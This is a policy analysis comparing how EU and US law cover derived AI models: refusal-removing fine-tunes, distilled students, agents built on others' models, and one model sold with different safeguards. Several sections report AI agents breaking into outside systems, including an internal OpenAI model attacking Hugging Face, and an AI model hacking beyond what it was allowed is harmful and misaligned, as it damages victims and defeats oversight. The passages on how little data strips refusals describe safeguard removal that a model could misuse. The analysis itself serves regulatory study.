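The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute to identify such models.

| Training compute | How EU law classes the model | Main duties of the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^23 FLOP, if the model generates language, or makes images or video from text | General-purpose AI model | Technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data |
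| Above 10^25 FLOP | Presumed to be a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk | All of the above, plus notifying the Commission, testing the model, reducing serious risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the weights |

The first mark comes from the guidelines and the second from the Act. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Providers of free, open-source models can skip most of the documentation unless the model has systemic risk.

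The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy", and its worked examples show why. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens falls below the first threshold, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while a model with only 0.6 billion parameters but 36 trillion tokens exceeds it, at 1.3 × 10^23. Estimates may also be off by 30%, so a developer could honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that had passed 10^25.

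An AI system is the product around a model, such as a chatbot or a hiring tool. The EU AI Act bans systems for a few purposes and classes others as high-risk, including those that rank job applicants. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and show that the product meets the rules before they sell it. Makers of most other systems have light duties, such as telling people they are talking to a machine.

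*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules.

The omnibus seems to have left the compute rules unchanged. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the lawmakers' reasons for each amendment, and none of the recitals is about compute thresholds or changes to other people's models. Neither topic is among the eight main changes listed in *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. This evidence is indirect, but it would be strange for both to leave out a new threshold.

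### What the one-third rule measures

A downstream modifier is someone who changes another developer's model. The European Commission considers the modifier to be the provider of the changed model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute.

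If the modifier trains all the weights, the number of parameters is the same before and after, so it cancels out:

modification compute ÷ original compute = (6 × parameters × new tokens) ÷ (6 × parameters × original tokens) = new tokens ÷ original tokens

The rule therefore measures how much new text the modifier used. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is 5 trillion. A fine-tune on 10 million tokens, or about a hundred novels, falls short of it by a factor of 500,000.

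Other fine-tunes fall even further below the threshold. Removing a model's refusals can take fewer than a million tokens, which is at least 5 million times too few. LoRA uses less compute per token, so a fine-tuner using it would need even more text to reach the threshold.

If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original developer used and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes one third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP when the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 when it doesn't. These fallbacks are usually stricter than the main rule. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the cutoff would drop from 5 trillion new tokens to about 79 billion. The 10-million-token fine-tune would still be about 8,000 times too small to reach it.

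The Commission chose a fraction instead of a fixed number so that the rule would treat large and small models equally. A model ten times as large needs ten times as much compute for both the original training and fine-tuning on the same text, so the fraction stays the same. But the longer the original developer trained a model, the more fine-tuning it takes to reach the threshold. In the Commission's examples, the 0.6-billion-parameter model would reach it after 12 trillion new tokens, and the much larger one after 1.1 trillion.

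The Commission gives three reasons for its line:

- A modification this large will probably change the model enough for regulators and customers to need new documentation.
- It will probably use enough new data to raise copyright questions.
- If the original model had systemic risk, the modification will probably change that risk in ways the original provider couldn't have foreseen.

These are good reasons to treat a very large modification as a new model, but they don't show that a smaller one is safe. The fine-tuning experiments show that it may not be. The Commission accepts that few modifications may meet the threshold today. It calls the rule "primarily forward-looking" and says it may change its approach.

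### Pair A: the fine-tune without refusals

Under the one-third rule, someone who fine-tunes away an open-weight model's refusals doesn't become its provider. The Commission could still try to argue otherwise, because its underlying test is whether the change significantly affects systemic risk, and one third is only an indicator of that. A change that takes a model from refusing almost every request for help with biological weapons to answering almost all of them would seem to meet the test.

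The fine-tuner would have a reasonable defence, though. The guidelines make an explicit exception for unusually capable models below 10^23 FLOP, but none for small modifications with large effects. The European Commission also says in its online FAQ that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they pass the one-third threshold. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

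The Act may also leave nobody responsible for a model. It covers models that someone supplies "in the course of a commercial activity", even for free, so it may not cover a hobbyist who posts an uncensored model. The duty doesn't pass to the website that hosts the model either. In the Commission's example, a developer who uploads a model to someone else's site is the provider.

When someone fine-tunes a closed model on the developer's own servers, the Commission decides case by case who made the modification, and says that control over the weights may be an important factor. OpenAI keeps control of the weights while its customers fine-tune GPT models, so it would probably remain responsible for the results.

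If the original model has systemic risk, its provider must keep assessing and reducing that risk for as long as the model is in use. The Commission justifies the one-third line by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of larger modifications, which implies that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones. The provider of a powerful open-weight model should therefore consider before release what happens when people remove the refusals. This is probably the Act's best protection against pair A, because it applies while the provider can still decide not to publish the weights.

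The duty to assess systemic risk doesn't cover every capable model. Llama-3-70B, at about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, is below the second threshold. Unless the Commission decides otherwise, neither Meta nor anyone who fine-tunes the model has to assess its systemic risk.

### Pair B: the distilled student

The European Commission considers a model's life to begin with the large first stage of training, and it counts anything the same provider does to the model afterwards, including distillation, quantisation and fine-tuning, as a further stage of the same model. A company that distils its own frontier model into a cheaper version therefore keeps its systemic-risk duties for that version, even if it is much weaker. The EU Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, may excuse some of the work if the developer can show that the cheaper version is similarly safe or safer.

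The rule is less clear when a developer trains the student from scratch. The Commission says a new model begins with a large first stage of training, which such a student has, but it also lists distillation among the techniques that make that starting point harder to identify.

A student model trained by a company other than the teacher model's developer is assessed as a new model. Suppose a company trains a student with 8 billion parameters from scratch on 1 trillion tokens, all generated by a rival's model. Training takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12), or 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, about half of the first threshold.

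The student model relies heavily on its teacher, but how much of the teacher's compute counts depends on the threshold. For the 10^23 threshold, the Commission counts only the compute that directly updates the student's weights. For the 10^25 threshold, it also counts the compute used to generate training data, including answers the company discarded, unless the data is public. The compute used to train the teacher counts towards neither threshold.

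Suppose the teacher uses 100 billion parameters for each token. At about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, generating 1 trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

| What the total includes | Total | Compared with 10^23 | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 4.8 × 10^22 | Below | About 200 times too low |
| Training the student and writing its data | 2.5 × 10^23 | Above, but the writing doesn't count here | About 40 times too low |
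| The same, if the company kept only one answer in ten | 2.0 × 10^24 | Above, but the writing doesn't count here | About 5 times too low |

Leaving out the writing keeps this student below the first threshold. Including it would put the student in the general-purpose class, which mostly means paperwork, but not in the systemic-risk class.

The one-third rule applies to the many students that are built from an existing model. By the earlier estimate, DeepSeek trained its 32-billion-parameter Qwen student with about 1/750 of the compute needed to become the student's provider. Yet the student easily beat GPT-4o at competition maths. That gain looks like a significant change in capabilities, which the rule is supposed to detect.

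Leaving out the teacher's training is defensible, because a developer often doesn't know how much compute went into a rival's model, and counting all of it would put even a very weak student in the top class. But the Act then measures the compute the developer used to make the student, and distillation is useful because it produces a capable model with less compute.

### Pair C: the agent on someone else's model

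When a firm builds an agent on another company's model, the Act gives the model's developer the duties for the model and the firm the duties for the agent. A company that builds an agent on its own model, as OpenAI did with Dots, has both sets of duties.

The division can shift if the developer doesn't sell in the EU. Suppose an American developer supplies a model to an American start-up, which sells an agent based on it in France. The European Commission still treats the developer as the model's provider, unless the developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU. If it has, the start-up becomes the provider and could have to assess the systemic risks of a model that it didn't train and may not be able to inspect.

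The start-up's duties for the agent itself depend on the agent's purpose. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk. An agent that reads email, spends money and runs commands on a computer usually isn't, though it could quickly do far more damage. Giving a chatbot tools, passwords and a loop to act in doesn't move it into a higher risk class if its purpose stays the same. Those features separate the products in pair C, so the system rules mostly fail to distinguish them.

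The model rules work better when the model has systemic risk, because its provider has to consider how people will use it. But the provider can't know every tool that customers will add. For high-risk systems, the omnibus addresses this by requiring the system's maker and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the maker needs to comply. This applies even to suppliers of open-source general-purpose models. Makers of ordinary agents aren't entitled to such an agreement, although they should receive the standard documentation for most models.

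The postponed dates also mean that identical products can face different rules. Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. The exemption covers a whole product type if the maker sold even one unit before the duties began. So if two firms build identical hiring agents, one launched in November 2027 and the other in January 2028, only the second has to meet the high-risk rules.

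The two products in pair C may also have different supervisors. As Orrick explains, the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the model rules, is now the sole supervisor of most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, so it would supervise both ChatGPT and Dots. If a start-up built a similar agent on an OpenAI model, the AI Office would supervise the model, and a national authority would usually supervise the agent.

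### Pair D: one model with two sets of safeguards

The Code of Practice glossary treats versions of a model with different safeguards as one model. Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so they count as one model, almost certainly one with systemic risk. Anthropic couldn't use Fable's filters to exclude it from that class, because the European Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to exclude a model. Safeguards do count towards the provider's duty to reduce risk.

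This is sensible, because filters can fail and a company can remove them. If safeguards could take a model out of the top class, a developer could avoid the strictest duties with a filtered version and then switch the filters off for paying customers. But the class doesn't distinguish Fable from Mythos, so the Commission would have to examine how they differ in Anthropic's risk assessment, including whether the checks on Mythos customers are good enough.

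The same approach covers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI fine-tuned to refuse less than GPT-5.6 Sol. Because OpenAI did the fine-tuning itself, the two are stages of one model, and OpenAI must assess the risks of both. If an outsider fine-tuned an open-weight model in the same way, the case would be pair A, and the outsider would probably have no duties. The legal result depends on who makes the change, even if the resulting models are equally dangerous.

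The omnibus takes a different approach to AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems designed to produce this material. It also bans any system without reasonable safeguards that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical changes. An app with good filters could therefore be legal while one without them is banned, even if both use the same image model.

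Like ESMA's definition of binary options, the ban depends on what the product does, whatever its name or size. Unlike the model rules, it also depends on the product's safeguards. The European Union gives examples such as refusal training, filters and abuse detection, and expects makers to respond when users find a way round them. What counts as a reasonable response depends partly on how the maker released the system, for example as open source.

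This approach may be difficult to extend to behaviour that is harder to test for than making a banned image, such as an agent breaking into a hospital's computers.

### The exceptions for unusual models

The Commission has two ways to cover a model that falls below its compute thresholds. Under the first, a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP still counts as general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The 8-billion-parameter student model might qualify, since it learned from a much stronger teacher. Conversely, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech doesn't count as general-purpose, even though it exceeds the threshold.

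The second is designation. The Commission can place a model in the systemic-risk class, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of scientific experts, if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The Act's criteria include how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use, so the Commission could consider some of the features that matter in pair C.

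Designation is most useful for pair B, where a small student might nearly match its teacher at a small fraction of the cost. It is much less useful for pair A, because an uncensored version of a two-year-old model can be dangerous without matching today's best models, and that standard rises as new models improve. The Commission would also need to find the model, test it and identify a provider who has to comply.

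### The case for a high threshold

Lowering the one-third threshold wouldn't solve the problem. To catch the 10-million-token fine-tune, the Commission would have to lower it from one third of the original compute to less than one part in 1.5 million. That threshold would also catch a law firm that trained the same model on 10 million tokens of legal drafting. Both fine-tunes use the same amount of compute, so no compute threshold can separate them.

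Having to process every model would also leave EU staff less time for the few dozen that could cause a catastrophe. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, or over 55,000 per staff member, and most are harmless or too small to matter.

The European Commission argues that a high threshold lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without an excessive burden. It has also limited the documentation required from modifiers who exceed the threshold to their own changes and new data, although those modifying a systemic-risk model would take on the full safety duties.

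These are strong arguments against a lower compute threshold, but weaker arguments for having no other test. The Commission could have kept the one-third threshold and added an exception for small modifications that greatly increase risk, as it did for small models with unusual abilities. Fine-tuners would have been less certain of their duties, but someone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards should expect its risk to change.

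### Enforcement and the research exemption

The Commission has been able to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, order a company to withdraw a model from the market, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions.

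The first big test concerns the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. In October, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the AI Office had sent both companies requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The office had found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting.

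*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only asked for information and was assessing the replies.

Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies to the break-ins, because they happened during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

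The defence looks strongest for models that were never on sale. OpenAI reported that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the attack on Hugging Face. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover even such models. The guidelines partly support this, because they treat a model as being on the market if a company uses it for internal work that is essential to a product or service for others. A research model that helps write OpenAI's products might qualify, but one that OpenAI only tests for hacking ability probably wouldn't.

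The defence is weaker for a model that customers could already use when it was tested, because the exemption covers only the period before a model reaches the market. If the Commission applies its reasoning on pair D here, switching off the safeguards for a test doesn't create a separate research model either.

In a case about tests before launch, a court would have to reconcile the exemption with the Commission's view that a model's life begins with the first stage of training, as does the provider's duty to assess its risks. If the exemption prevails, a developer would have no duties for an unfiltered copy that breaks into a company's computers a month before launch, even though it would have duties for the filtered model it later sells.

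## Which lookalikes do US rules catch, and which slip through?

US state laws cover the versions of a frontier model that its own developer releases, including both Fable and Mythos (pair D), but almost nothing that outsiders make from it. They probably miss an outsider's fine-tune that removes refusals (pair A), a rival's distilled student model (pair B) and a start-up's agent (pair C). Lawmakers in California and New York had written broader rules, but these never took effect.

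### California's rule on copies and fine-tunes

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers had to take reasonable care to keep both the model and its "derivatives" from causing mass casualties or similarly grave harm. The final text, which the legal database AGORA reproduces in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), counted these as derivatives:

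- an unmodified copy
- a copy changed in some way other than fine-tuning
- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations
- a copy combined with other software, which would include an agent wrapper

Anyone who used more than 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a model became its developer. Below that line, the original developer remained responsible.

An earlier draft set the threshold at 25% of the original model's compute. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz supported that rule because someone who adds less than a quarter is relying mostly on the original developer's work, and the original developer should still bear the consequences. In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced the percentage with the fixed number. The two thresholds are close for a model trained with 10^26 operations. For a model trained with ten times as many, the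 fixed threshold would make the fine-tuner responsible after about an eighth as much compute as the 25% rule.

In *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the committee doubted its own threshold, which would make the original developer guarantee a model's safety through any fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third of the original compute. The committee wasn't sure that anyone could do this. It cited a leaked figure of 13 trillion training tokens for GPT-4, and OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one 65-millionth of the leaked figure. It proposed letting a state agency adjust the threshold from 2027, when there might be better evidence on how much fine-tuning makes a safe model unsafe.

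The final text also seems to contain a drafting mistake. The committee's version covered every fine-tune below the computing threshold, but the final version covered only those whose computing cost more than $10 million. Mowshowitz cites estimates that 10^26 operations cost $70 million to $110 million in 2024. At those prices, fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens would cost a few dollars. Read literally, the bill covered an exact copy of a frontier model but not a cheap fine-tune that removed its refusals. The developer would still have had to plan for such fine-tunes, because its safety tests had to consider later modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

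The bill's sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, two advocacy groups. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, arguing that developers could be liable for uses they didn't control, and that liability should rest with the user who intended harm. Mowshowitz has responded to similar arguments that ending a developer's responsibility at the first fine-tune would be much like having no rules for open-weight models. The Chamber's argument is weakest for pair A, because developers can easily foresee that someone will remove a model's refusals.

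Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. That is an argument for covering more models, but the law he signed a year later also covers only the largest ones and has no rule on derivatives.

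### New York's distillation clause

New York's RAISE Act originally dealt with pair B. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these, if the distilled model's computing cost more than $5 million. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defines distillation as training a smaller model on a larger one, or on its outputs, to give the smaller model "similar or equivalent capabilities".

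This clause would have caught few student models. The $5 million threshold counted only the final training run, and at 2024 prices that sum would have bought roughly 5 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^24 operations. Fine-tuning DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student took about 1.5 × 10^21 operations, which would have cost between $1,000 and $1,700. Its teacher, R1, was also too small to count as a frontier model. Even a student that cost more than $5 million would have been exempt unless its maker had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models.

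The clause would therefore have applied mainly to large developers. It would still have been useful, because a large developer can distil its best model into a smaller one trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

Hochul signed the Act on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* quotes her complaint that the Act imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced much of the text with California's and removed the distillation clause. Her complaint was general, so lawmakers probably dropped the clause because California had no equivalent, rather than because anyone had shown that it was a bad idea.

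Opponents of the Act had objected to far more than this clause. In November 2025, a political fund called Leading the Future said it would campaign against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had promoted the Act. Bores replied that the group wanted no regulation at all, according to Newsio's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act* (2025).

The amendment also removed a less noticed requirement that was relevant to three of the four pairs. Developers would have had to describe how they tested whether someone could increase the risk of critical harm by modifying the model (pair A), using it to create another frontier model (pair B) or combining it with other software (pair C). The amended Act requires developers to assess catastrophic risks but doesn't mention these ways of increasing them.

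### Who the current laws cover

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Their definitions are nearly identical (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025; New York State Senate, 2026). Both define a frontier model as a foundation model (a general model that people can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 operations.

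| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Frontier developer, meaning anyone who trains a frontier model | Publish a short report on each new or "substantially modified" model, report critical safety incidents, and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| Large frontier developer, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | All of the above, plus publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and report to the state on risks from its internal use of models |

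A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

The states' compute threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Llama-3-70B took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train, roughly a sixteenth of the states' threshold, so neither state's law applies to it or to a version fine-tuned to remove its refusals.

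The revenue threshold counts sales, not investment, so a start-up that had raised billions could train a frontier model and avoid the heavier duties until its sales passed the threshold. A small subsidiary of a large company could not avoid them this way, because the laws combine the revenue of all affiliated companies.

Smaller frontier developers need to report only basic facts, such as the release date, languages, intended uses and general restrictions on use. New York's penalties for missing reports and misleading statements (up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones) apply only to large frontier developers.

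### Does a fine-tune inherit the original compute?

Both laws count the compute from the original training run plus the compute for any later fine-tuning and other "material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier foundation model. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 2 × 10^25 to improve it, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered.

The wording is less clear when two companies are involved. Suppose one company trains an open-weight model using 2 × 10^26 operations, and another fine-tunes it using 10^19.

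The compute used to train the original model might count toward the fine-tuned model's total. The definition includes the original training run without requiring that the same company carried it out, and "the developer" could mean the outside company that did the fine-tuning. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the New York law covers them.

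Alternatively, only the outsider's own compute might count. Nearly all the duties fall on frontier developers, and to be one, a person must be someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. The outsider has used one ten-millionth of that amount. Davis Wright Tremaine also tells organisations to ask whether their own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

The own-compute reading seems stronger, because otherwise the words about what the person has used would add little. It also fits the California legislature's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Oddly, though, the fine-tuned model could still meet the definition of a frontier model, while the person who made it would not be a frontier developer and would not have to report on it.

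Even if a court chose the inheritance reading, it would do little about pair A. An outsider with modest revenue would have to publish the short report, which could truthfully list "answering any question" as the intended use. Neither law would require the outsider to test the model or restore its refusals.

The laws are more useful before the original developer releases the weights. Both treat making a model available for others to modify or copy as deployment, so publishing the weights counts. A large frontier developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments by the time it deploys a model, and those assessments should arguably cover the foreseeable removal of the model's refusals. But the developer may publish the weights even if the assessments are alarming. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have prohibited a release that created an unreasonable risk of critical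 harm.

### When is a model "substantially modified"?

A frontier developer must publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified version of an existing model. Neither law defines "substantially modified". Each large developer must instead explain in its safety framework how it decides whether a modification requires a new report. One company could count any major change to its filters, and another could count only retraining.

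This freedom matters most for pair D. In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% and kept the name. If Anthropic changed only the filters, whether California required a new report would have depended largely on Anthropic's own definition. GPT-5.6-Cyber is a clearer case, because OpenAI retrained the model to refuse less and hack better.

The reports may also leave out some differences between the products in pair D. They must list "generally applicable" restrictions on use, which might not include the special terms a developer gives to vetted customers.

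A large developer must still follow the framework it has published. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. An office within New York's financial regulator will also have the power to make rules under the Act, and could presumably define "substantially modified". Cooley notes that California gave its agency no similar power.

### The four pairs under state law

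The table assumes that the original model in each pair took more than 10^26 operations.

| Pair | What the laws cover | What they probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| A: chat model and fine-tune without refusals | The original model | The outsider's fine-tune |
| B: teacher and distilled student | The teacher | The student, unless its maker used more than 10^26 operations |
| C: chatbot and agent | The model, and its developer's assessment of how it could cause harm | A start-up's agent built on that model |
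| D: one model with two sets of safeguards | Both versions | Later changes to the safeguards that the developer doesn't consider substantial |

For pair B, US law is weaker than EU law when a company distils its own model. The EU generally treats the distilled version as a further stage of the same model. Under the state laws, a small student model that the company trained from scratch probably counts as a separate model, and the compute used to train the student alone may be far below the threshold.

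For pair C, Davis Wright Tremaine explains that a company that only builds applications on other developers' models is not a frontier developer. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* similarly notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act put duties only on model developers, whereas SB 1047 also covered auditors and companies that supply computing power.

The laws also exclude harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". This exclusion might apply if an agent ran a ready-made hacking program and the model only wrote up the results, but a model that found the flaw and chose the target almost certainly contributed. The laws' definition of catastrophic risk also explicitly includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so a developer that assessed its model only as a chatbot would be ignoring one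 of the listed risks.

State law is clearer than EU law about models that developers use internally. Large developers must assess catastrophic risks from internal use and normally send the state a summary every three months. The incident-reporting rules are weaker. California requires reports mainly when an incident causes death, injury or catastrophic harm, or when a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. KQED reported that OpenAI therefore had no duty under SB 53 to report the July attack on Hugging Face.

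### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 concerned a developer's reading of its own framework and began about five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the successor to its programming model GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model the company had treated as High in hacking capability. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but couldn't rule it out.

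The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's new AI safety law by not putting in place safeguards that its own framework called for. The framework required them for models with high hacking risk, to guard against behaviour such as deception and sabotage of safety research. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests hadn't found this ability.

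OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such independence. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the framework didn't look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's position is hard to reconcile with its caution about hacking. It treated the model as a high hacking risk because it couldn't rule out that risk, but it skipped the extra safeguards though it couldn't rule out long-range autonomy either. A court might still accept that the framework was unclear, especially as OpenAI wrote it as a voluntary policy before SB 53 made it binding.

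There seems to have been no public ruling or fine. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company basically has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the summer's break-ins. He had already opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed the company (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Department of Justice, 2026) says that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Bonta also accuses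 OpenAI of obstructing state investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026).

California has called OpenAI a public nuisance in a lawsuit, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). Nuisance law has no compute threshold, so in principle a state could use it against the maker of a small but dangerous fine-tuned model. But the remedy would be slow and would usually come after the harm.

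### Federal action

The federal government has acted against particular products without publishing a general rule for them. The Commerce Department's export controls kept both products in pair D, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market until 1 July, even though Fable had strong filters. A jailbreak had prompted the controls, so the government had a reason not to rely on those filters.

The withdrawal worked because Anthropic ran the models on its own servers. It would have done little about an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

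A June executive order also called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's October article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging whether a fine-tune, a distilled version or a new agent would need a fresh review.

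Federal policy on distillation is mainly about theft. On 22 April, a House committee advanced a bill that would create a public list of those responsible for extracting capabilities from American models and authorise sanctions against them. The next day the White House issued a memo on distillation by foreign companies, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* notes that in the memo the White House also accepts legitimate distillation, including for open-weight models.

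These measures depend on how a company got the teacher model's answers. Two student models could be equally dangerous, but the government would pursue only the company that took the answers without permission. The measures might still reduce the number of dangerous student models by making frontier models harder to copy.

Federal law could also replace the state rules. In June, OpenAI proposed that Congress adopt the main parts of SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois bill as national law and stop states from making their own rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls this "reverse federalism". The White House also wants Congress to override state AI laws. If Congress copied the current definitions and blocked state laws, pairs A, B and C would slip through nationwide, and no state could close the gap by itself.

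### The case for narrow laws

Narrow laws are easier to pass. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, told KQED that he had worked with Newsom on a meaningful law that the governor would sign. A broader bill would have covered no lookalikes if Newsom had vetoed it, as he did SB 1047.

Compute and revenue thresholds are also easier to follow. A company can estimate both figures before it starts training, but it can't know then how a fine-tune will change a model's behaviour. If every fine-tune of a frontier model needed a risk assessment, small firms would have to pay for tests that only a large developer could easily afford. The California legislature wanted to track the most advanced models while sparing smaller companies, and a high threshold does that.

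This is a good argument for limiting the expensive duties to large developers. As with the EU's threshold, it is a weaker argument for having no rule on deliberately removing a frontier model's safeguards. Such a rule would be hard to enforce because many uploaders are anonymous or live abroad, but it could at least apply to companies that sell the altered models in California or New York.

The legislature recognized that SB 53's narrow scope might need to change. The law includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. It also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend any updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" each year. The department must consider how easily a company can tell whether the law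 covers it, and whether outsiders can check. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can change the definitions. The required review doesn't include the term "substantially modified".

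## Can anyone show that two models are equally risky?

Test results alone can't show that two models are equally risky. They can reveal differences, but models with identical results may still differ in rare failures or in how they behave when nobody is testing them. EU rules nevertheless let a developer skip some safety work for a model that closely resembles one with acceptable risks. US regulators have cleared medical devices on a similar basis for 50 years, with mixed results.

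### The EU test for similar models

Developers who sign the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" if it compares well with a safe reference model. They make this comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a model could qualify with respect to biological weapons risk but not hacking risk.

A reference model must meet three criteria:

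- The developer has fully assessed the model, found its risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a report. A model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 doesn't need this assessment.
- The developer knows enough about the model's design, behaviour and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models, and for anyone else's if the developer has everything a full assessment would need, including the weights.
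- There is no other good reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks. The developer can disregard measurement error and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
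3. The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, propensities, tools or safeguards that would foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reason to expect one.

A model that qualifies escapes several duties:

| Usual duty | When the developer is excused |
|---|---|
| Have qualified outsiders test the model | For each risk where the model qualifies |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | For each risk where the model qualifies |
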